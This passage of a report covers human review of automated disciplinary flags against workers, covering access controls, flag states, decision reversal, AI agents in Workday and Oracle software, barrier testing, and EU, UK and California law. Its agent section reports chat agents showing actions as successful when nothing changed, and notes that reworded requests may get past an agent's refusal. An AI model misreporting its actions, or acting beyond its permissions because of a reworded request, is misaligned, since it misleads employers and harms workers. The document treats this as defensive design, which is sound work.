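The principles behind this arrangement appear in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from NIST, the US government's standards institute. One of them, least privilege, means giving each user or program only the access its task requires. *AC-6 Least Privilege*, a copy of NIST's text, applies the rule to system processes as well as people. For example, software that looks for absences needs to read leave records but doesn't need to be able to change salaries.

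Separation of duties means dividing a process among several people so that nobody can abuse it alone. Whoever sets the threshold for raising flags should not also rule on them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces NIST's advice that staff who administer access permissions should not also administer the audit logs. Otherwise, one administrator could give the flagging software access to payroll and then delete the record of it. NIST also points out that violations can span several systems. A manager who can't sign disciplinary decisions may still be able to cut someone's hours in the scheduling program, so the employer has to check each person's permissions across all its systems.

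Dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve an action before it can happen. The second review takes time, so dual authorisation suits dismissals better than minor warnings. The invented employer's reviewers don't have time for a second review of all 180 flags they uphold, but if 20 of those could lead to dismissal, reviewing only the 20 would take about seven hours. NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder, and rotation may also stop two colleagues from routinely signing whatever the other has signed.

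The decision service should control every dismissal, suspension and disciplinary loss of pay, whatever prompted it. No flag caused Diallo's dismissal, so controls on flags alone would not have stopped it. A rule requiring a signature for every dismissal probably would have, if it also covered the order to disable his key card.

The barrier applies only to actions an employer takes because it considers an absence unexcused, so ordinary pay calculations can continue without signatures. An hourly worker who was not at work may have no hours to claim. But if a broken scanner fails to record someone's hours, that person can lose wages without any flag. Workers therefore also need a quick way to correct their time records.

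### The permitted steps

The flag store records the state of each flag and allows only the changes in this table.

| Current state | Next state | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | Under review | A reviewer opens the flag under their own login |
| Under review | Rejected | The reviewer signs a decision that the evidence does not support the flag |
| Under review | Worker heard | The reviewer records the worker's answer, or how and when they asked if no answer came |
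| Worker heard | Upheld or rejected | The reviewer signs a decision with evidence and reasons |
| Upheld | Applied | The decision service checks the required signatures and makes the stated change |
| Upheld | Rejected | A second authorised person refuses to sign and gives reasons |
| Applied | Reversed | An authorised person signs a reversal and every affected system confirms it |
| Raised, under review, worker heard or upheld | Expired | The deadline passes before the required signatures are in place |

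The table has no row that takes a flag directly from "raised" to "applied", so the software can't punish a worker over a flag that nobody opened. A reviewer must ask the worker about a flag before upholding it, but can reject it without contacting them.

Each signature approves only the specific change being signed. If the second signer thinks a suspension should be a warning, the reviewer has to sign a new decision. This prevents a manager from getting approval for a mild measure and then applying a harsher one.

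### What happens if nobody reviews a flag

If nobody has reviewed a flag by its deadline, say after 14 days, it should expire automatically and have no effect. NIST recommends the same for temporary computer accounts, which should end after a set period "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator".

Some designs do the opposite and apply the flag if no one reviews it in time, so a shortage of reviewers leads to punishments, as in the earlier example with the looser threshold.

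Other designs escalate the flag to someone more senior, which helps only if that person has time. If the 400 leftover flags in that example went to one manager with 20 hours a month, each would get three minutes. The employer would also have to decide what happens when the manager doesn't respond, so escalated flags still need an expiry date.

Approval software may leave the employer to decide what happens to a flag that nobody reviews in time. Oracle sells business software, including personnel systems, and its *Keep humans in control of AI-generated content* describes a step that pauses an AI workflow until a reviewer acts or the step times out. An employer that used such a step for discipline would need to make sure the flag expired at the timeout, because a workflow that continued could apply it.

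Some guilty workers escape when flags expire, about 33 a month in the same example. Which flags expire depends on the order of review. If reviewers start with attendance flags, which take 10 minutes each, about 186 fraud flags expire. If they start with fraud flags, which take 45 minutes each, about 760 flags expire, nearly all of them for attendance. An employer could reasonably accept the larger number if the fraud flags are much more serious.

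Expiry would have no effect if the flagging software raised the same flag again the next day, so the flag store should reject a second flag about the same event unless there is new evidence. Reviewers might also let flags against their friends expire. Regular counts of each reviewer's expired flags would make that easier to notice. Managers should not see that a flag has expired, since some would assume the worker got away with something.

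### How flags get around the barrier

Even if the flagging software can't write to payroll, a worker can still lose money when another program or a person acts on a flag. NIST therefore treats controlling where information travels as separate from controlling who may open it.

Attendance points are a common indirect route. Suppose an employer adds a point for each unexcused absence and considers dismissal at ten. Nobody reviews the individual points because each seems trivial, and the person who reviews the dismissal checks only that they add up to ten. Even if just one point in 20 is wrong, and the errors are independent, about 40% of workers with exactly ten points have at least one they should not have:

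1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Each of those workers should still be below the limit. The remedy is to treat every point as an employment action that needs a signed decision. Whenever someone needs the total, the software should also recalculate it from the decisions still in force. If the software stores only a running total, a point may remain in the total after the decision behind it is reversed.

Bonus formulas and shift-allocation programs can use a flag without producing a visible decision. Ola's fraud scores, for example, affected which trips drivers received. An employer can limit these programs to a fixed list of inputs that excludes unreviewed flags, counts of flags and any score based on them. A safe-driving bonus could still depend on events caught on camera, but only those a reviewer has upheld. Waiting for review will delay some bonuses, so the employer should pay the undisputed part on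 time.

A manager who sees a worker's score on a dashboard may give that worker fewer shifts or a poor appraisal without mentioning the score, and the score then affects the employment record indirectly. Only reviewers should therefore be able to read stored flags. However, a manager who can't see that someone's attendance has fallen might miss a chance to offer help. The employer can still show managers facts they need for their work, such as who is absent today, without the label "unexcused" or a risk score. If a manager may know of an explanation for a flag, such as a broken scanner, the reviewer can ask.

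If five supervisors share one login, a signature doesn't show which of them upheld a flag, and NIST warns of this lack of accountability. The same problem arises if a developer stores a reviewer's password in a program so that the program can approve decisions overnight. Each reviewer needs an individual account, and the decision service should reject signatures from any account that belongs to a program.

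The software should require a separate signature, with separate evidence, for each flag that a reviewer upholds, because bulk approval lets someone sign 50 decisions with one click. It can safely allow bulk rejection when one fault explains many flags, such as a gate that recorded no swipes one morning. Rejecting those flags individually would only make the affected workers wait longer for the mistake to be corrected.

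Copies of flags are the hardest to keep out of employment records. Someone may export the week's flags to a spreadsheet, or an automatic email may leave the accusation in a manager's inbox after a reviewer has rejected it. NIST notes that information outside a system's control may need additional protection. Other programs should link to the flag instead of copying it, so that the accusation is hidden everywhere once a reviewer rejects it. The employer should also block exports and keep accusations out of notification emails.

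The employer needs rejected flags to calculate precision and build test cases, and a worker may need them in a legal dispute. Rather than delete them all, the employer can keep them in the flag store, where managers can't read them, and remove names once it no longer needs the names.

### Reversing a decision in every system

Suppose an employer suspends a worker without pay for three days because of a flag, then discovers that the flag was wrong. Payroll has deducted €300, the access system has disabled the worker's badge, and the scheduling program has given the next week's shifts to someone else. The personnel file contains a warning, and the lost days have put the worker below the threshold for a bonus. Changing the flag's status to "rejected" would not undo any of these effects.

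To make reversal possible, the decision service needs to number each decision and attach that number to every change that follows from it. When someone signs a reversal, the service can find all those changes and send each system a correction, but it must first cancel any pending steps. In Diallo's case, each completed order triggered another, so the next order could have undone a correction that had just reached one of the systems.

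The corrections should compensate for the mistake instead of restoring an old copy of the record. If the worker received a pay rise after the suspension, restoring the earlier payroll entry would erase the rise. A new entry for €300 repays the lost wages and leaves the rise in place. A person may need to sort out the lost shifts, because taking them back from a colleague would harm the colleague instead.

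Each system that received the flag should confirm that it has corrected its record, and the flag should be marked "reversed" only when all of them have. If five systems each process a reversal correctly 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, about 23% of reversals will be incomplete. The employer should assign each incomplete reversal to a named person and tell the worker what remains to be corrected. NIST's controls for personal information include notice of correction or deletion. The employer should also send that notice to anyone outside the company who received the accusation, such as a licensing authority.

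Software cannot undo some effects, such as colleagues' lasting suspicion or a case that a regulator has already opened. An employer can reduce this harm by waiting until the appeal period ends before telling outsiders, unless the law or an immediate danger requires an earlier report.

### What AI agents can change in personnel software

Vendors of personnel software now offer AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The administrator guide from Workday (2026), whose personnel and payroll software many large employers use, describes two ways to give an agent access. In delegate mode, the agent acts for a particular user and can do only what both the user's permissions and the agent's enabled skills allow. In ambient mode, it acts without a user, on a schedule or in response to an event, under its own permissions.

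Ambient mode suits a flagging agent if the employer sets the permissions narrowly. An administrator can let the agent view a type of data but not modify it, and connections between programs have equivalent settings. The employer could therefore let the agent read attendance and leave records but not change them. Workday recommends granting agents the minimum access they need, and its Financial Audit Agent has read-only access to financial data and no access to personnel data.

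Delegate mode is harder to secure because the agent can use the manager's permissions. Workday's self-service agent has tools with which a manager can

- approve, send back or deny time entries for several workers at once;
- create records of working time for up to 20 workers in one request;
- request additions to or deductions from a worker's pay;
- start performance reviews for an entire team.

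None of the agent's listed tools dismisses a worker or issues a warning, but denying someone's hours can also cost them pay. Employers can connect agents from other companies through a gateway that offers all the public commands of two main types that programs use to read and change Workday data. What those agents can do depends on the permissions the employer grants, so they might be able to dismiss workers even though Workday's own agent has no listed tool for it.

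Suppose a manager has a list of 30 attendance flags and asks the agent to deny the hours of everyone on it. If the manager is allowed to deny those hours, the agent may be able to do so too. Workday's audit log would show that the agent made the changes on the manager's behalf, so each change would have a person's name beside it even though nobody had examined any of the flags.

The employer can prevent this by making sure the agent can't sign for the manager, for example by requiring the manager to log in to the decision service separately and sign for each worker. It could also switch off the skill that includes the risky bulk denial feature, but managers would apparently lose bulk approval too, which is harmless and part of the same skill.

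Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Workday warns that these skills can misinterpret questions, for example by mistaking Tuesday for Monday. An agent that did this while denying hours could penalise people for the wrong day. Workday also says that when someone tries to use the agent on another person's behalf, the chat may at first show an action as successful although nothing has changed in the system. After reversing a decision through an agent, it is therefore worth checking the employment record itself.

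An investigation may need records from more than one company. VentureBeat's *The AI agent bottleneck isn't model performance* explains that when people reach Workday's agent through Google's Gemini, Gemini keeps only logs of the interaction, while the main audit trail stays in Workday. The audit trail could show that a manager's agent denied 30 people's hours, but the manager's reason might appear only in the Gemini conversation.

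Oracle's approval steps depend heavily on how a developer sets them up. Oracle describes human approval as a check before an agent takes important actions, such as creating a high-stakes purchase order. In Oracle's *Tutorial*, the developer creates an approval form and workflow, registers the approval as a tool, and modifies the agent to call it. This setup is weaker than a permission check if the agent can also write to the record directly, because a mistake in the agent's instructions could lead it to skip the approval.

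"Human approval" may also mean that users approve their own requests. A user's post on Oracle's customer forum, *Human-in-the-Loop Feature for AI Agent Approvals*, reports that an approval option for agents' tools adds only a self-approval step. One forum post is weak evidence, and Oracle may have changed the option since. An employer can check by having a manager request a change and seeing who receives the approval request.

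Software can't add flags to employment records if it has no ability to write to them. Oracle's *Connecting Agents to Live Fusion Data* describes how the person who builds an agent defines which personnel data it can reach and which functions it can use on that data. The agent in the worked example only looks up workers' details, and an agent that raises flags needs little more access than that.

### Testing the barrier with forbidden changes

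An employer should try to break the barrier between flags and employment records before relying on it. Security teams call this penetration testing, which is in NIST's catalogue of security controls. Testers can create records for fictitious workers and then attempt changes that should be blocked, using the same accounts and connections as the real software.

| Attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|
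| Use the flagging software's account to issue a warning, deduct pay, disable a badge and remove a shift | Every system refuses |
| Submit a decision without a signature, evidence or reasons | The decision service refuses |
| Reuse a valid signature for another worker or a harsher penalty | The decision service refuses |
| Sign a dismissal twice as the same person | The decision service refuses |
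| Leave a flag unopened until after its deadline | The flag expires and no record changes |
| Give one of two otherwise identical workers a flag, then calculate bonuses and shifts | Both workers get the same result |
| Log in as a manager and ask an AI agent to deny the hours of flagged workers | No hours change |
| Apply a decision and then reverse it | Every system corrects its records |

Testers should also make one properly authorised change, which must succeed. If it fails too, the forbidden changes may have been refused only because the test connection was broken. Testers should inspect the record after each forbidden attempt, because a program can display an error and still save the change or queue it for later.

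The comparison between two identical workers would catch indirect effects that a permissions test would miss. If the shift program is partly random, testers should run the comparison many times to see whether flagged workers do worse on average.

An AI agent's refusal in a chat is weak evidence that it can't take a forbidden action, because it might comply with a differently worded request. Sending the command directly with the agent's credentials is a stronger test. If those credentials lack the permission, the agent can't carry out the command, however a request is worded. If only the agent's instructions prevent the action, the employer would need hundreds of varied attempts to estimate how often those instructions fail.

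Workday provides a report of the security policies that apply to each agent skill, which is a good place to start looking for excessive permissions. The employer should also test the settings by attempting changes. Passing these tests in a practice environment may not be enough, since Workday says that customers must configure its agent management system separately in each environment. The employer should repeat the most important tests on an invented worker in the live system, after making sure that they can't trigger a real payment or message.

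It should run the tests again after software updates and whenever it connects a new program. Changes to the skills and tools of Workday's self-service agent can take up to 10 minutes to take effect, so a test run right after someone removes a permission could be misleading.

### Urgent safety blocks

A passenger's report that a driver has just assaulted her can't wait for two people to approve a response. NIST cautions that dual authorisation carries risks when public safety requires an immediate response. It also describes an audited override, which lets designated people bypass normal access rules under defined conditions, such as a threat to human life, and records that they did so.

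An employer could allow a similar override for a short list of dangers. An on-call manager could block a driver from taking passengers, but could not dismiss the driver or stop their pay. The block would end automatically after 24 hours unless an authorised person examined the evidence and signed an extension.

When even a few minutes matter, as when someone seems to be emptying a stolen account, the employer could let software start the block, using a permission that covers only this temporary measure. The software must not be able to renew the block or start another over the same event, because a one-day limit could then turn into weeks.

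The list of dangers has to stay short, because almost any flag can sound urgent. NIST's guidance on disabling the accounts of high-risk users covers people for whom "reliable evidence" indicates an intention to cause harm or a risk that others will cause harm through them. A low rating or a suspicious detour would not meet that standard. The guidance also calls for close coordination with legal and human resources staff.

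If the block expires automatically, a violent driver could return to work because nobody read the report. The software should alert the on-call reviewer immediately and a senior manager several hours before the block ends. Escalation is more practical here than for attendance flags because reports of violence should be rare. If the company regularly fails to examine them within a day, it needs more people on call.

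### Careless decisions with valid signatures

The decision service can check that a reviewer has attached evidence, but it can't ensure that the reviewer's judgement is sound. If the reviewers attach a screenshot of the attendance software to each of the 585 flags, write "no leave recorded" and sign, the paperwork will be complete, but the employer will still punish 495 innocent workers. An auditor might later notice the identical reasons, but the workers would already have received their warnings.

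Someone must administer the barrier, and an administrator with enough access can usually remove it. Separate audit logs make its removal easier to discover but do not prevent it. Senior managers could also order changes to the permissions if the queue became inconvenient, so workers' representatives have good reason to ask for the test results as well as a description of the design.

Small employers can't use all of these safeguards. The owner of a ten-person firm may run the payroll, write the rota and decide on dismissals herself, so software permissions can't divide those duties between people. She can stop her attendance app from deducting pay automatically, but her workers still depend on her to check whether the app is right.

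## What does the law require of the reviewer?

Laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California generally call for a reviewer with the power to reject a flag, but they are much vaguer about what evidence the reviewer must examine. The EU's Platform Work Directive has the clearest rule on timing, forbidding labour platforms from suspending anyone without a human decision. Most member states missed the December 2026 deadline for putting the directive into national law.

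| Law | Applies from | Must a person decide first? | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Yes, unless an exception applies | The employer must be able to show that it complied |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due 2 December 2026 | Yes | Courts can order the platform to disclose evidence |
| EU AI Act, employment systems | 2 December 2027 | No, but a person must be able to intervene | No special rule for workers' claims |
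| California's SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Yes, if the employer relies mainly on software | The employer, once someone shows that it used the software |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | February 2026 | Usually not | The employer must be able to show that it complied |

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the worker obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision, but all of this can happen after the decision takes effect.

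Employers can't easily rely on these exceptions for discipline. A worker who fears losing the job can hardly consent freely, and automation is rarely necessary for a contract if a manager could have made the same decision. Most employers therefore argue that Article 22 does not apply because a person was involved.

Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 limit that argument. They require human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who checks only the attendance software, which never received the worker's approved leave for 3 March, has arguably not considered all the relevant data, because the leave system is an obvious place to look. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and they set no minimum for how much a reviewer must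 check.

The GDPR requires employers to show that they comply. National procedural rules can weaken this requirement in practice. The Amsterdam District Court, for example, accepted Uber's description of its reviewers because the drivers had not disputed it.

Article 22 can also miss small penalties that accumulate. A single attendance point probably does not affect a worker as significantly as a dismissal, so software may be able to add it without review. If a manager later dismisses the worker for reaching ten points, the employer can say that a person made the only significant decision.

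### When the score is the decision

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated how likely a woman was to repay a loan, and a bank then refused to lend to her. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighed her data and argued that the bank had made the decision.

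The court ruled that calculating the score counts as the decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when it chooses whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, the bank might not know how the score worked, and neither might have to explain it.

The closest workplace parallel is a vendor that sells fraud scores to employers. If the employers nearly always dismiss people with high scores, the vendor may be making automated decisions even though each employer has a reviewer. It is less clear how far the reasoning extends to an employer that produces its own flags, although the effect on the worker is the same.

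The court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The skilled reviewer in the invented example upholds only 180 of 585 flags, or 31%, so a flag does not determine the outcome. But if 95% of flags were right, the same reviewer would uphold about 87% of them. That could look much like rubber-stamping, so a court would need to know what else the reviewer examined.

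*SCHUFA* could help workers whose employer can show some human involvement. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal denied one Uber driver an explanation of the algorithm because Uber had interviewed him, but that was eight months before *SCHUFA*. A driver in his position could now argue that the fraud flag was itself the decision. In February 2025, the Court of Justice added in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people subject to such automated decisions are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

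### Is Article 22 about to change?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. The proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would weaken one of the main objections to automated dismissal. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, criticises the proposal for moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

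The Council, which represents the member states, seems to have rejected the idea. In March 2026, EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of the Article 22 changes from an early compromise text in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Summaries by the law firm Lewis Silkin, in *Digital Rulebook* (2026), and by the Society for Computers & Law, in *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, mention no change to Article 22. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the summaries could have omitted a change.

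The Council wants to make it easier to refuse "excessive" requests for personal data. Lewis Silkin gives the example of someone who sends many near-identical requests solely to harm the company. Workers often depend on data requests to find out about a flag, as the drivers in the French and Amsterdam cases did. A driver who asks why his account is blocked should not fit that description, but an employer might claim he does and delay answering.

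None of these changes is law yet. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

### A human decision for every suspension

The Platform Work Directive (EUR-Lex, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) avoids the argument over "solely". Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any equally detrimental decision, "shall be taken by a human being". The rule protects self-employed people as well as employees.

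Uber's temporary fraud blocks would have broken this rule as soon as they started. The article makes no exception for emergencies, so if a passenger reports an assault at night, a platform would need someone on call to block the driver. The short automatic block suggested earlier for the most urgent cases would be hard to reconcile with the text.

The directive is less clear about how good the decision must be. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and these staff need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job, which addresses the fear that kept staff in the Polish job centres from correcting an algorithm. However, these guarantees cover people who oversee and evaluate the systems' effects, while the rule on suspensions requires only "a human being". A court may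 well apply the guarantees and the suspension rule to the same reviewer, but a platform could argue that the clerk who signs suspensions needs neither the training nor the protection.

Workers can also contest a decision after it is made. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension no later than the day it takes effect, and provide a contact person who can discuss the facts. If the worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated reply. It must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights, or pay adequate compensation if correction is impossible.

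The deadlines for answering a review request and correcting a decision can conflict. Read literally, the law requires the platform to correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it, but gives the platform two weeks from receiving a request to answer it. A driver who asks for a review on day 10 may receive the answer on day 24, ten days after the deadline for correction.

Some self-employed drivers may have no right to this review. The article on explanations and reviews excludes "business users" as defined in a separate EU regulation on online platforms. That regulation covers many traders who sell to consumers through an app. It has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints, but the Society for Computers & Law reports that the Digital Omnibus would repeal parts of it. A person would still have to make the original decision about these drivers.

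If a worker argues that no person really decided on a suspension, national law determines who has the burden of proof. The directive shifts that burden to the platform in disputes over whether someone is an employee, once the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work. It also does so if a worker presents facts suggesting that the platform dismissed them for using their rights under the directive. Courts must also be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. In the Amsterdam case, a judge with that power could have ordered the platform to disclose the Kraków team's records of the three drivers, which the drivers had no other way to obtain.

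Besides the review of individual cases, the directive requires platforms to evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved. If individual decisions have infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent similar decisions, including switching the system off where appropriate. Article 22 contains no comparable duty to look for patterns across cases.

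Few workers can use these rights yet. By late November 2026, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had put the directive into national law, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), and eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" when the deadline arrived, The Brussels Times reported. A directive binds governments, so a driver generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Until their own country puts the directive into law, drivers have to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing employment law.

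Human Rights Watch says that employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive and that some governments may be waiting in the hope of a weaker version. The Commission can take late countries to court, and Human Rights Watch notes that Germany was ordered to pay €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing a directive on whistleblowers.

### The AI Act's duty to provide oversight

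The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if employers use it to monitor and evaluate workers or to make decisions about promotion or dismissal. Developers must design such systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under the Act, overseers should also be able to recognise automation bias.

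The rules for employment systems, including these duties, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in 2026. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported agreement in May on changes to the timetable, and the EU adopted them on 29 June.

The Act requires that a person be able to intervene, but it does not require someone to examine every flag before the employer acts on it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, it requires at least two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for dismissals.

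The Act may not cover simple software at all. It defines AI by a system's ability to infer how to produce its output, which excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The rule that flags a scheduled worker with no gate swipe and no recorded leave may therefore fall outside the Act. Article 22, however, covers automated processing of any kind, including the chain of simple orders that shut out Ibrahim Diallo.

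### "Solely" and "primarily" in California

California's SB 947 divides an employer's reliance on software into three levels. Suppose a fraud score prompts an investigation of a cashier. If the manager dismisses her because of the score alone, the employer has relied solely on the software, which the law forbids. If the manager reads her file but gives the score the most weight, the employer has relied primarily on it, and someone must corroborate the decision. If the manager finds a video of her taking money and dismisses her for that, the law requires no corroboration, because the score only started the investigation.

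The boundary between the last two cases is uncertain because the law does not define "primarily relies", as the National Law Review points out. An employer has a reason to say that its managers weighed many things, since this would free it from both the corroboration and notice requirements.

Under SB 947's final text, a reviewer may corroborate a decision with the data behind the software's output "or other relevant corroborating or supporting information", such as personnel files, work samples or interviews with witnesses. In the leave example, the reviewer could see in the attendance data a scheduled shift with no swipe and no recorded leave, and confirm the flag even though it is wrong. If software flags a driver for poor ratings, the reviewer could apparently use the customer reviews behind those ratings. The law doesn't expressly require anyone to ask the worker.

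An earlier version of the bill was stricter. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as it stood in June 2026.

| | June draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
| Reviewer's task | Conduct an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision, if necessary with the software's own data |
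| What workers can request | A copy of up to 12 months of their data | A description of their data |

Dropping the independent investigation removed the requirement most likely to uncover the missing leave. Workers also lost a useful check, because a description such as "attendance records for March" would not show them that the entry for 3 March was wrong. Uber and Lyft opposed the bill, and the law leaves out most of the app-based drivers whom California treats as independent contractors.

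One strong protection survived. The employer may not use the software's output to discipline or dismiss a worker if the employer can't corroborate it or the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". As under Duolingo's revised guidelines, output without supporting evidence is rejected. But a reviewer who never opens the leave system has no reason to conclude that the attendance record is incomplete.

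An employer that relies primarily on software must also send the worker a separate notice when it announces the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, state that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the software's output, and name a contact. If the statement about human review is false, it could later be useful evidence against the employer. However, the worker first learns about the software after the decision has been made, and the law creates no right to appeal.

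The burden of proof is better for workers than under most of the other laws. Once someone shows that the employer used such software to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. But it is difficult to show that the software was used. An employer that claims it did not rely primarily on software sends no notice and need not describe the data, so the worker may never learn that there was a flag.

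A drafting error adds some doubt about whether the rule covers dismissals. The sentence that shifts the burden refers first to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and later to a "disciplinary or termination decision". "Deactivation" seems to be left over from the earlier draft. The National Law Review sensibly reads the rule as covering dismissals, but an employer could dispute that.

The law may also not cover actions taken before anyone is formally disciplined. It does not specify whether an unpaid suspension during an investigation, or an automatic deduction from a leave balance, is a disciplinary decision. Its definition of an automated decision system excludes databases and "identity and access management tools", so the law might not have stopped the software from disabling Diallo's key card.

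The penalty is $500 per violation. If the invented employer skipped review and punished all 585 workers flagged in a month, with one violation each, it could owe $292,500. Its two reviewers' 240 hours would cost $12,000 at $50 an hour, so skipping review would save money only if fewer than about 4% of violations led to a penalty. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. It gives workers no standalone right to sue, although the National Law Review expects some to try through a state law that lets employees pursue labour code penalties.

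Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that the bill would impose heavy compliance costs, expose even small employers to litigation over any mistake, and discourage tools that could reduce bias. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, partly because it required notice for "even the most innocuous tools". The final law limits its corroboration and notice requirements to discipline and dismissal, which addresses some of these concerns, but a small firm still has to find someone to corroborate the decision.

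Larger California businesses must also follow the state privacy agency's regulations, which SB 947 leaves in place. These define human involvement more fully. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who looked only at the attendance record would have trouble meeting the second condition.

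The privacy regulations also cover independent contractors, but they don't forbid employers from making decisions without human involvement. An employer that does so must meet other duties, such as giving notice and, in many cases, letting people opt out or appeal to a person. Businesses that already use the software have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

### Review after the decision in the United Kingdom

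The UK has moved in the direction the Commission proposed for the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction in Article 22 with permission to automate most significant decisions, provided that the employer informs the worker about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter rules apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

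As long as the safeguards work, data protection law therefore allows an employer to let software suspend someone and have a person look at the case only if the worker objects. Employment law may still prevent this, because an employee with enough service can claim unfair dismissal if the employer followed an unreasonable procedure.

The Act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The requirement that review be meaningful is therefore in the statute itself, whereas EU regulators had to infer it from the word "solely". Whether involvement is meaningful depends partly on how much the decision relies on profiling, and the government can add detail through regulations.

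The ICO, the UK regulator, says in its guidance that reviewers should weigh and interpret the software's recommendation and consider all the available input data as well as additional factors. They must also have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. In the leave example, this would require more of the reviewer than California's minimum, though an employer can ignore guidance more easily than a statute.

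Under this definition, a single queue can produce both human and automated decisions. In the ICO's recruitment case study, the manager's decisions on green candidates probably had meaningful human involvement, but the manager rejected red candidates after only a glance, so those decisions probably did not. The candidates rejected this way would be entitled to the safeguards for automated decisions, but an employer that believed all its decisions were human would not have offered those safeguards.

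### Can a review requirement make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies and found two problems. People are often unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies still make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because having a person involved appears to solve the problem, and they let agencies and vendors shift blame for mistakes to front-line staff.

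Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, told the Assembly committee that the bill would not prohibit the software, and offered "a human in the loop" as the safeguard. If reviewers usually uphold wrong flags, this reassurance could help an employer defend a system that people would otherwise reject.

Whether a review requirement reduces harm depends on what the employer would have done without it. Suppose the employer will definitely use the invented software if the law requires review, but would otherwise either use it unreviewed or not use it at all. The software would lead to 99 innocent workers being punished with the skilled reviewer and 495 without review. Ignoring any mistakes managers would make on their own, the requirement reduces the expected number of innocent workers punished if the chance of unreviewed use was above 20% (99 ÷ 495).

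If the reviewer upholds every flag, a review requirement can't reduce the number of automated employment actions and may increase it. Green's argument is therefore strongest against laws that accept almost any human involvement. He does not measure how often oversight rules lead organisations to adopt software they would otherwise have avoided. Amazon and Uber automated parts of their systems without a law specifying how to review flags, which suggests that many employers would use the software without oversight rules.

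Johann Laux accepts much of the criticism but thinks lawmakers can design oversight that allows for unreliable reviewers. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) compares overseers with officials in a democracy, who are subject to checks and accountability because the public doesn't assume they are competent and honest. For a review queue, this could mean independent second decisions, published reasons and outside audits. His reply is persuasive, but those safeguards also need testing, as the mixed results for second opinions showed.

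*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that a person may be involved to correct errors, explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the affected person with respect. It calls on lawmakers to specify which of these roles they expect the person to fill. A contact person who listens to a suspended driver may be valuable even without preventing many mistakes, but an employer should not cite that person's involvement as proof that its dismissals are accurate.

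Green would instead require an organisation to justify the algorithm before using it and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and reject government systems. In a workplace, unions could take on part of that role. The Platform Work Directive moves in this direction. It requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or changing them substantially, and it requires larger platforms to pay for an expert to help the representatives.

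None of the laws discussed here expressly requires employers to measure how often their reviewers uphold wrong flags before they start acting on flags. Such a requirement would address Green's concern more directly than requiring another signature. It would also burden small firms, since testing two types of flag in the invented example took 110 hours, so lawmakers could begin with large employers and with flags that can lead to suspension or dismissal.
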